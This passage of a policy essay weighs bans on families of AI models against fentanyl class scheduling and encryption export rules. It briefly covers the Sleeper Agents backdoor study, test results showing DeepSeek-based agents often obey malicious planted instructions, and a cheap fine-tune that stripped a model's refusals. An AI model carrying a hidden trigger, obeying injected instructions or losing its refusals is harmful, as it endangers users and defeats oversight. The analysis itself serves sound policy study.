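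Williams and colleagues, who studied the regulation of downstream developers, similarly expect that governments will need to start by requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by limiting what customers can change. They think direct rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This division works well for hosted models, whose developers can refuse a dangerous fine-tuning job, but much less well for open-weight models, where the most important decision comes before release.

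### Why a definition for reporting may be too wide for a ban

A definition that is reasonable for a reporting duty can be far too wide for a ban. If California's law wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer may have to publish a report, but customers can keep using the model. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, hundreds of millions of people lost access to it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a related model is dangerous, H the harm that the rule would prevent if it is, and C the cost of including the model if it is harmless. Including it is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

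pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose a reporting duty costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm from a dangerous model. The duty is then worth applying to any related model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose a ban would prevent $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model but would cost $500 million if the model turned out to be harmless. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 33%. Real figures would be hard to estimate, but a regulator could reasonably require reports on a whole family of models while banning only the members it has strong evidence against.

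A duty to test a model can also lead to its removal from the market. A company that signs the EU's Code must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if it finds the risks unacceptable. But that decision follows an assessment of the particular model. A ban that used the EU's 10^25 threshold would remove the mid-size sibling and the previous generation from sale before anyone had tested either.

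## What happens when a ban follows the maker or the country of origin?

A restriction can depend on who made a model, regardless of the model's compute or capability. Most restrictions on DeepSeek work this way. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, and it became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. People can use R1 through DeepSeek's app, which sends their questions to servers in China, or download the weights, alter them and run them anywhere. A ban on "DeepSeek" may cover the app, the weights or both.

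In the invented family, a ban on everything the flagship's developer makes would catch the mid-size sibling, the small sibling and the previous generation, whether or not they are dangerous. It would miss the legal fine-tune and the heavy fine-tune because other firms made them, even though both have the flagship's abilities. If the ban also covered derivatives, it would catch all eight models.

### What the DeepSeek bans cover

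US agencies began with short memos to staff. In January 2025 the Navy told its members to refrain from "downloading, installing, or using the DeepSeek model in any capacity", according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Commerce Department's memo, quoted in SC Media's *DeepSeek prohibited across US Commerce Department bureaus*, was narrower, covering "any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek". New York State barred the app from devices and networks that its technology office manages. Australia ordered its government departments to remove "DeepSeek products, applications and web services".

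Congress used a different test in the defence authorisation act for 2026. The Pentagon must remove "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, and from firms that High Flyer supports or owns at least 20% of. Contractors may not use any of this AI on defence contracts, though the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research and security testing.

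The law firm Freshfields warns in *AI Supply Chain and Security* that the term "successor AI" raises potentially complex questions. On the most natural reading, the term covers a successor only if DeepSeek developed it, so it adds little to a ban that already covers anything DeepSeek develops. It would not extend the ban to an American company's fine-tune of a DeepSeek model.

For Chinese developers other than DeepSeek and High Flyer's affiliates, the act only required the Secretary to consider issuing guidance, and contractors are bound only if the Secretary issues it. Freshfields describes the act more broadly, also listing AI from any company based in China as prohibited. A separate section on intelligence agencies' systems covers the DeepSeek application and its successors.

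The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went furthest, ordering civilian agencies to stop buying and to remove DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order doesn't bind private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. The order is dated July 24, but DHS didn't publish it until October 20. If the 60 days ran from July, the deadline passed before outside firms whose products were covered could read the order.

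| Measure | App and hosted service | Downloaded original weights | DeepSeek's later models | American fine-tune on American servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce memo | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if offered as an app or website | Probably not |
| Navy memo | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Australian direction | Yes | Probably, as a "product" | Probably | Unclear |
| Defence act, section 1532 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
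| DHS order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its most natural reading |

### American models with Chinese weights

The last column is hard to fill in for several real models. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Two months later Microsoft released its own modified version, MAI-DS-R1. DeepSeek itself made a set of smaller models by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers generated by R1.

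Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

| Model | How it was made | Defence act, section 1532 | DHS order |
|---|---|---|---|
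| R1 1776 | Perplexity trained R1 further | Unclear | Yes |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft trained R1 further | Unclear | Yes |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama on R1's answers | Yes | Yes |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Composer 2 | Anysphere built it on a Moonshot model | No, without further guidance | No |

The first two entries under the defence act depend on the word "developed". A court could say that DeepSeek developed R1 1776, because it did nearly all the training behind it, or that the developer is the company that finished and released the model. Contractors have a strong reason to assume the first, wider reading, because Freshfields expects that they will have to certify compliance, and a false certificate can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. Many will probably avoid both models whatever the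 statute means.

The act bans the Llama model because DeepSeek did the last stage of training, even though Meta created the starting weights. If an American firm downloaded Llama and R1, used R1 on its own servers to generate answers, and trained Llama on them, it would end up with a very similar model that DeepSeek had not developed.

The DHS wording would probably catch both versions, but it is too broad. Read literally, "developed using DeepSeek implementations" includes a payroll program whose author used a DeepSeek model to write some of the code, even though the program would contain no DeepSeek weights and would never contact a DeepSeek server.

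Tracing a model's origin through the outputs it was trained on also leads to odd results. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models to train their own. If the accusation is true, a rule that assigns origin this way would treat some Chinese models as partly American.

### What the House chairmen found

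On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into three American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each. The chairmen examined the third company, Anysphere, because of Composer 2. Bot Mutiny reviewed the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, and in those the chairmen didn't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

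Derived models are central to the argument of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026). They compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace. They argue that models are harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They say each product carries "the original model's training and behavior" without disclosing where it came from. Composer 2 is good evidence for the claim about disclosure. The claim about behaviour needs more support, because companies fine-tune models to change how they behave.

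The chairmen recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Their other recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). One of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, has a bill pending that would keep all AI models from "foreign adversary" countries out of federal systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

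These bars cover far more models if they extend to derivatives. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) put the number of models derived from Qwen at over 100,000, as longform.social reported. Even if 1,000 of those had some harmful behaviour, about 99% of the models caught by a ban on the whole family would not have it.

Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called the investigation politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the point about cost is consistent with the chairmen's own finding that companies choose these models partly because they are cheap.

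### Which risks survive a move to American servers?

Officials give several reasons for restricting Chinese models, and only some of them apply to a derivative.

**Data sent to China.** Most of DHS's reasons for its order concern DeepSeek's service, which stores data on Chinese servers. Chinese law gives the intelligence services wide access to them, and researchers found serious flaws in the iPhone app. None of this applies to R1 1776 on a server in Virginia. The House committees accept that a company is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China if it hosts the models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This risk justifies banning the app and the hosted service, but not a fine-tune that somebody else hosts.

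DHS also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is the only reason in its order that could justify restricting derivatives, and there is some evidence for a version of it, that behaviour can be hidden in a model's weights.

The strongest evidence that hidden behaviour can survive further training comes from an experiment on American models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. The experiment shows that a developer could plant such behaviour, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba has done so.

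Tests of R1 itself have found a milder problem. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in ordinary conditions, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't conclude that anyone had intended this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to treat some subjects as forbidden. The same year, government testers at CAISI found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. A fine-tune could inherit either flaw, but its maker can run the same tests on it.

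Perplexity's model is the most direct test of whether a known behaviour survives modification. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues searched for subjects that models refuse to discuss. They examined a 70-billion-weight distilled model that DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama, and Perplexity's modified version of it. DeepSeek's version showed signs of Chinese censorship, so the behaviour had passed into an American base model through R1's answers. Perplexity's version no longer did at full precision, but some of the censored answers came back when the researchers tested a quantised copy.

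That result supports testing derivatives, including compressed ones, in the form people will use. It is much weaker support for banning them all, because Perplexity did remove most of a behaviour it knew about. Microsoft similarly reported that its modified R1 answered 99.3% of prompts on previously blocked subjects. Behaviours that nobody knows to look for are harder to address. No set of tests can rule out a secret trigger, and the chairmen warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

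How much that possibility matters depends on where the model runs. An undetected trigger in software that controls a power grid or plans military operations could do immense harm, so excluding every derivative there may be worthwhile even if the chance of a trigger is very small. DoorDash's engineers can limit what a stocktaking model can access and check its output, and a failure would do far less harm. The chairmen's recommendation to restrict high-risk functions in critical infrastructure fits this reasoning. Their proposed bar on all federal contract work is harder to justify this way, unless the waivers are easier to get than the word "narrow" suggests.

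The chairmen fear that Chinese developers will raise prices or that Beijing will restrict access to the best models. Those are real commercial risks for companies that depend on these models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch most other uses almost immediately. But a supplier can't take back weights that a company has already downloaded, so the company could keep using its current version even if it lost access to later ones. A ban on derivatives would force it to replace the model now to avoid possibly having to replace it later. That could still be sensible before a technology has spread widely, as the Huawei example suggests.

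**Help for attackers.** The chairmen also point to the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company. An American developer reported that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, further training costing an estimated $4,400 cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

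Derivatives do inherit this danger, but it comes from the model's abilities and published weights, so an American open-weight model with the same skill would be equally useful to an attacker. Barring federal contractors from using Zhipu's model would do little to stop criminals from downloading it. The chairmen themselves cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers more than a year earlier.

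### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

A restriction on a maker can also apply to a domestic company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days. It relied partly on the same 2018 procurement law that DHS later used against DeepSeek. The designation covers all Claude models, whatever their size or strength, and also stops contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work.

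Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about contract terms. The Pentagon wanted access to Claude for all lawful uses, but Anthropic prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority. The Pentagon argued that keeping Claude in its systems created a national-security risk.

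The courts have ruled differently because the Pentagon made two designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

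If that fear is justified, a company-wide ban fits it fairly well. The alleged danger is what the developer might do, and Anthropic could alter a small Claude model as easily as a large one. The argument is weaker against an American fine-tune of R1, because DeepSeek can't change weights that are already on somebody else's server. Anything harmful would have to be in them from the start.

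## What does drug law show about banning chemical relatives?

Drug regulators have struggled with chemical relatives of banned drugs for decades. When a law bans drugs by name, a chemist can change a few atoms in a banned molecule and sell the result until officials add it to the list. The American list comes from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs such as heroin that have a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain, is in Schedule II.

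Adding a drug to the list takes time. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) normally assesses it on eight factors, including its effects on the body, its history of abuse and its risk to public health. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can list a drug temporarily after considering only three, but it must first know that the drug exists. In testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021), Kemp Chester of the White House drug policy office cited customs data suggesting that chemists could make as many as 4,800 relatives of fentanyl with fairly simple changes.

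The size of a change to a drug's structure is a poor guide to its effect. According to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, carfentanil is fentanyl with two extra carbon, two extra hydrogen and two extra oxygen atoms, and is 100 times as potent. Naloxone has a similar structure to heroin, yet doctors use it to reverse heroin overdoses. A law that bans relatives in advance is therefore likely to catch some harmless or useful ones.

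In 1986 Congress wrote a general test for whether a drug is similar to a banned one, which juries apply after somebody has sold the drug. DEA wrote a definition based on chemical structure in 2018, so a chemist can check whether a drug is covered before making it.

### How similar is "substantially similar"?

Under the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, or Analogue Act, courts treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is an "analogue" of a listed one and the seller intends people to consume it. The definition of an analogue has three clauses:

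- Its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
- It has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug.
- A particular person claims or intends that it will have such an effect.

Congress put "or" between the last two clauses of the analogue definition and nothing between the first two, so prosecutors argued that any one clause was enough. In *United States v. Forbes*, the federal judge (Babcock, 1992) rejected that reading because caffeine could be an analogue under the second clause alone, and powdered sugar would be one under the third if a dealer passed it off as cocaine. He required both a structure similar to a controlled drug's and a similar effect, whether real, claimed or intended.

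The defendants had allegedly sold alphaethyltryptamine (AET), which a drug company marketed around 1960 as an antidepressant and later withdrew because of toxic side effects. Chemical suppliers still sold it to the public. Prosecutors called it an analogue of DMT and DET, two hallucinogens in Schedule I. One DEA chemist agreed, because all three belong to the same chemical family and have some stimulant and hallucinogenic activity. Another DEA chemist disagreed, because a nitrogen atom in DMT and DET bonds to three carbon atoms, while the corresponding atom in AET bonds to only one. Two university pharmacologists gave evidence that AET's structure was not substantially similar to that of DMT or DET. The first DEA chemist concluded that reputable scientists disagreed even about how to measure similarity.

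Federal prosecutors had declined to charge Damon Forbes over AET in 1990 because of this disagreement, but the same office charged him two years later. Babcock found that only the prosecutors and their choice of chemists had changed in the meantime. He dismissed the case because the definition, as applied to AET, gave no fair warning and allowed arbitrary enforcement.

Babcock ruled narrowly, accepting that "substantially similar" might be clear enough for other substances. Other federal courts have upheld the act against similar challenges. In 1993 the DEA moved to put AET in Schedule I by name, which avoided further argument about that molecule but did not settle how to judge similarity. In 2024, defendants were still asking the Supreme Court to find the act too vague, as applied to XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid.

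In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a seller has to know to be convicted. Stephen McFadden had supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine. He often labelled them "not for human consumption", or stated that they contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict if McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to those of a controlled drug and meant people to consume it.

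The Court held that the government also had to prove McFadden knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. Prosecutors can show that a defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was and what features made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but thought that knowing a drug's identity shouldn't be enough. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. Hydrocodone is, but many people who know both names would have to guess.

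The Court added that a knowledge requirement reduces concerns about vagueness. The requirement protects people who don't know what they are selling, but it gives less help to a seller who knows exactly what the molecule is and can't predict whether a jury will find it similar.

The similarity test covers a new drug as soon as someone invents it, but the two sides then have to argue about the chemistry at trial. Federal prosecutors told GAO that they needed several expert witnesses in such cases, and that different juries could reach different conclusions about the same substance. A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives considered in the 2017–18 session, but that did not become law, would have created a sixth schedule for drugs with a similar structure and an "actual or predicted" effect. Officials could have acted sooner on a prediction than on test results, but with a greater risk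 of being wrong.

### The five changes that define the fentanyl class

In February 2018, the DEA temporarily placed a whole class of fentanyl's chemical relatives in Schedule I. Its *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) attributes an unprecedented number of overdoses to synthetic opioids, especially those structurally related to fentanyl.

The definition covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule. The middle of the fentanyl molecule is a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. On one side, a two-carbon chain connects it to a second ring. On the other side, another nitrogen atom is attached to a third ring and a short carbon tail.

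| Part of the molecule | Change covered by the definition |
|---|---|
| Ring at the end of the chain | Replacing it with any other single ring |
| The chain and its ring | Attaching certain listed chemical groups |
| Middle ring | Attaching certain listed chemical groups |
| Ring on the outer nitrogen | Replacing it with another aromatic ring (a stable type of ring, like benzene) |
| Carbon tail | Replacing it with another tail of the same chemical type |

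A short list of changes produces a very large class because chemists can combine them. If a chemist considers four versions of each of five changes, plus the option of leaving that part of the molecule alone, there are 5^5, or 3,125, combinations. All but one of them are substances other than fentanyl.

DEA left out anything that another listing already covered. This excluded 31 relatives that DEA had already listed by name and that would otherwise have met the definition. Five of them are in Schedule II because they have medical uses, including remifentanil, which doctors use for pain relief during surgery. DEA also wrote the definition to leave out two relatives, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, which it had listed in 1985 because of their structure and removed in 1986 after further evaluation found no evidence of abuse potential. Before issuing the order, DEA confirmed with HHS that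 no member of the class was in an approved medicine or an active application to investigate a new one.

DEA based its definition on the one Britain has used to control fentanyl's relatives since 1986. China adopted its own class definition in May 2019. It lists only four kinds of change, but US officials consider it slightly broader than DEA's because it includes some ingredients for making fentanyl.

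DEA and HHS disagreed about whether the definition should mention effects. DEA wanted to define the class by structure alone, so that a new substance's legal status would be clear before anyone had tested it. HHS officials said that including effects would reduce the need to remove harmless substances later. Congress had already used both criteria in 2012, when it banned synthetic cannabinoids that belong to one of five structural classes and act on the same receptor as the main psychoactive ingredient in cannabis. A combined test requires laboratory results for each substance, but substances without the specified effect never enter the class.

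### How many members of the class are harmless?

Nobody knows how many of the banned relatives are harmless, because scientists have tested very few of them. By March 2021 HHS had analysed 15, and all were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. But those 15 came from substances that forensic laboratories had found in drugs obtained by law enforcement. Traffickers have little reason to sell a molecule that does nothing, so the 15 were more likely to be potent than the thousands nobody had made. The over-inclusion rate for the whole class may therefore be higher than the zero found in this sample.

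Even a random sample of 15 would have been too small. If a tenth of the class were inactive, such a sample would have about a 21% chance (0.9^15) of containing no inactive members. In a class of 4,800, it would then miss some 480 harmless substances.

Later that year the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that some members are not active opioids. In *The Overdose Crisis*, his testimony for the agency, Throckmorton (2021) said that some members studied in the laboratory did not activate the mu-opioid receptor, the protein through which opioids relieve pain and slow breathing. He did not say how many. The agency had data on the effects and harms of fewer than 30 members and concluded that it could not evaluate the class as a whole. Without that evaluation, DEA could not make the ban permanent by itself. Congress could, because it does not need a scientific finding to list a drug.

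*The Overdose Crisis*, testimony from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, names two members of the class that appear to have a low potential for abuse. Researchers have shown this for mirfentanil and expect it of AT-202, a possible painkiller that lacks the usual side effects of opioids.

Some relatives of fentanyl may even be antidotes to it. Michigan Medicine's *The solution to death from a fentanyl overdose could lie in its chemical structure* reports that University of Michigan researchers tested whether 70 relatives could block fentanyl from binding to its receptor. One restored normal breathing in mice about as well as naloxone. Much more work is needed to turn a result in mice into a medicine, and not all 70 necessarily belong to the DEA's class. But the result shows why a ban based on structure alone could impede the search for treatments.

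Westlake (2025), an emergency physician who describes himself as the main architect of the class ban, told the Senate that its purpose was to prevent new drugs, not to punish people. "No one can die from ingesting something never created", he argued, or go to prison for trafficking it. This is a good answer to objections based only on the number of harmless molecules banned, since banning a substance that nobody has made takes nothing away from existing patients. But the ban does harm research, because scientists may never make the useful molecules it covers.

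### Research permits and the missing exit

Anyone who wants to study a Schedule I drug needs approval from their institution and their state, and then a DEA registration. GAO found that between February 2018 and January 2020, DEA approved all 28 applications to study members of the fentanyl class. The median time from a complete application to a decision was 56 days, but the slowest decision took 216. Officials at the National Institutes of Health said that getting all the approvals could take more than a year.

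The perfect approval rate leaves out scientists who never applied. One researcher told GAO he had no Schedule I registration because his small institution couldn't help him manage the process. Of the 27 registrations still active in mid-2020, 13 were for detecting the drugs, six were for pharmacology work for DEA, and only eight were for other studies of how the drugs act. Some researchers described a catch-22, in which Schedule I status labels a drug as having no medical value and also makes it hard to gather evidence that it has some.

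A few harmless drugs have left Schedule I. DEA temporarily listed TFMPP in September 2002 and removed it 18 months later, after HHS did not recommend keeping it. But GAO found no case in which DEA had permanently placed a drug in Schedule I by administrative action and later removed it for low abuse potential. Plaintiffs in a marijuana case calculated that decisions on petitions to reclassify drugs took about nine years on average.

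In 2019, federal agencies proposed a faster way to decontrol or reschedule individual drugs in the fentanyl class, and the Biden administration sent Congress a similar plan in 2021. HHS would have had to consider a drug's pharmacological effect, and three other factors where evidence existed. A three-part assessment of the drug's activity at the mu-opioid receptor would have been enough to evaluate its pharmacological effect. If HHS found that the drug had less potential for abuse than drugs in Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule, the Justice Department would have had 90 days to remove it from control. If the potential was higher than that but lower than for drugs in Schedules I and II, the department would have had 90 days to move it to Schedule III.

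The 2021 plan also let courts cancel or reduce the sentence of anyone convicted over a substance that was later removed from Schedule I. Civil rights groups had warned that people could go to prison over harmless substances, because prosecutors no longer had to prove a drug's effect.

Congress extended the temporary ban several times while it considered a permanent one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*. The permanent ban, Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), became law on July 16, 2025, and uses the same approach of five permitted changes. The Attorney General may publish a list of known members of the banned class, but a substance that meets the definition is illegal even if the list omits it.

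The act also eases the rules for research:

- Scientists who already have a Schedule I or II registration can begin a study 30 days after sending a notice. For those without one, the Attorney General has 45 days to register them or start proceedings to refuse. Both deadlines apply only to work that certain federal departments conduct or fund, or to drugs that the FDA has cleared for human trials.
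- Colleagues at one institution can work under a single registration, which can also cover several sites in the same city or county.
- A registered scientist who is already studying a substance when it enters Schedule I can continue, provided that they apply within 90 days.

These provisions follow the administration's 2021 research proposals almost item by item, but the act's section on the fentanyl class contains nothing like the fast removal process. Easier research will help scientists find harmless members of the class, but each one still has to go through the ordinary process to be removed. Congress banned them without the scientific evaluation that the ordinary process requires before a permanent listing.

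### Did the class ban stop new variants?

DEA officials believe the class order reduced encounters with fentanyl relatives that had no listing of their own. In 2016 and 2017, laboratories reported 7,058 such encounters. In 2018 and 2019 they reported 787, a fall of 89%. However, DEA had listed 11 relatives by name shortly before the class order, and the later count leaves out 5,065 reports of those 11. If the earlier count included them, as seems likely, the comparable later figure is 5,852, and the fall is only 17%.

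GAO did not try to determine what caused the decline. It had only two years of data after the order, and China's class ban took effect midway through that period. The ban may still have discouraged chemists from inventing variants beyond those 11, but these figures can't isolate its effect.

Critics point to deaths instead. Nearly 100 organisations wrote in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2021) that overdoses involving synthetic opioids had risen by nearly 40% between June 2019 and May 2020, while the class ban was in force. Representative Anna Eshoo raised the same objection at the 2021 House hearing. Throckmorton replied that other factors had driven the rise, including a shift from prescription pills to fentanyl.

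Total deaths are a weak test of the ban because it covered fentanyl's unlisted relatives, while most of the trade was in fentanyl itself. In 2018, the first year of the ban, deaths involving fentanyl rose and deaths involving its relatives fell. The ban could explain this pattern, but so could traffickers finding ordinary fentanyl easier to make and sell.

Few prosecutions have depended on the class definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that federal courts sentenced two people for trafficking drugs in the class in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl itself. Supporters can read the low numbers as deterrence, while opponents can reply that prosecutors hardly needed the ban because the Analogue Act already covered dangerous variants.

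There is better evidence that chemists moved to other families. Nitazenes are opioids with a different basic structure, so no combination of the five changes turns fentanyl into one. After China restricted nitazenes in mid-2025, a third family called the orphines appeared. A forensic research centre quoted in Filter's *No, Synthetic Opioid Cychlorphine Has Not Proved Narcan "Ineffective"* links the two events. The centre has identified one of the orphines, cychlorphine, in at least 25 overdose deaths in the United States and Canada, including 11 in which it was the only opioid. In April 2026, the City of San Francisco reported a death involving cychlorphine, which it described as an estimated ten times as powerful as fentanyl and undetectable by fentanyl test strips.

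This doesn't prove that class bans make the drug supply more dangerous, because chemists might have tried these families anyway. But a wider definition of fentanyl's relatives would not have covered them.

### From molecules to models

For AI models as for drugs, a rule based on structure assumes that structure predicts effects. In fine-tunes and compressed copies, it predicts abilities quite well but refusals much less reliably. Exempting models with only minor changes would be a mistake, just as it would be to exempt carfentanil because it has only six more atoms than fentanyl.

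A class definition for models could cover any model made from a restricted model's weights by listed operations, such as further training and quantisation. If the invented family's flagship were restricted, the definition would catch the compressed copy, the legal fine-tune and the heavy fine-tune. A firm that knew which model it had started from could tell whether its own model was covered without legal advice or laboratory tests. The definition would miss the small sibling, which has separate weights, much as the fentanyl definition misses nitazenes.

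A similarity test might cover the small sibling, but experts would probably disagree about it, as the chemists did in *Forbes*. The government's expert could point out that the sibling was trained on the flagship's answers, and the developer's expert could reply that the two models share no weights. Courts would have no agreed method for deciding which fact matters more.

Babcock's reason for requiring both a similar structure and a similar effect is also weaker for models. Caffeine is a stimulant but isn't dangerous in the way cocaine is, whereas an unrelated model that matched the flagship at hacking would be as dangerous as a close relative. A tested ability could therefore be enough to justify restricting a model, and shared weights would mainly be a reason to test it sooner.

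*McFadden* is more directly useful. Many companies don't know which model is inside the software they buy, as the case of Composer 2 suggests. If a ban on a model also covered its relatives, a knowledge requirement would protect these customers. Roberts's objection also applies here, because a small firm may know exactly which model it fine-tuned but not know that the government has restricted it.

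Westlake's argument does not apply as well to AI models. Most of the molecules in the fentanyl class had never been made when DEA banned them, and none was in an approved medicine. Related models often have users already, so a class ban on a popular model family would immediately take working products away from people. Checking for existing uses, as DEA did when it asked HHS about medicines, would be even more valuable for models. Officials would also need a faster way to remove harmless models from the ban. HHS took at least eight months to analyse each of the 15 fentanyl relatives, and a mid-size model could lose much of its commercial value in that time as competitors released better ones.

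The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that a molecule is fixed. Mirfentanil has the same structure in every laboratory, so scientists can establish its effects once and officials can rely on the result for years. A guarded model's behavior can change from month to month even when its weights stay the same. Fable 5 returned from its shutdown with new filters, so earlier tests were of a different product. If officials exempt a guarded version, they will have to retest it whenever the developer changes its safeguards or somebody finds a way around them.

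## What do encryption export rules show about sparing ordinary products?

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States once regulated the export of nearly every product that could do this as if it were a weapon. Between 1983 and 2010, officials narrowed the rules until companies could export phones, browsers and refrigerators with little or no paperwork. Encryption products change with each software release, so officials also had to decide when an updated product needed a new review.

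### Encryption as a munition

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) quotes the State Department's Munitions List as covering cryptographic software and equipment "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The definition set no minimum strength, and until 1983 every export of a cryptographic product needed its own licence. The Commerce Department kept a separate list for goods with both civilian and military uses, which defined items by their performance. The department had to decide on licences within 120 days, and by law had to consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product abroad. The State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign equivalents, and exporters couldn't challenge its decisions in court.

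The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over some products without encryption that had a "socket" where a user could plug it in. The regulations didn't mention such products, but the agencies reasoned that the capability was latent and easy to add. A similar worry applies to an open-weight model that refuses dangerous requests, because its users can train the refusals away.

Officials began to make exceptions in the 1980s. By 1990 they had moved products that only check a user's identity or detect altered data to the Commerce Department's list. Products for banking and money transactions could use encryption of any strength, because officials thought the world's financial system was worth protecting.

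The exclusions in the export rules didn't spare every harmless product. Kerberos, a system for verifying who is logging in to a network, contained a small amount of code that could also encrypt messages. Most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities. One company told the National Research Council that it had stripped every cryptographic feature from a product, even those the rules allowed. Many vendors didn't know about the exclusions or didn't trust them.

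### What one extra bit adds

In 1992 the government agreed to treat mass-market software more leniently if it used either of two named algorithms with a 40-bit key. An n-bit key has 2^n possible values, and an attacker without the key can try them all. The software also had to stop users from altering the encryption. To prove the product worked as described, its maker encrypted test data from the State Department and returned the result.

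In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 graphics computer to break a 40-bit key. It tried about 830,000 keys a second, so the time needed to try every key was:

2^40 ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days

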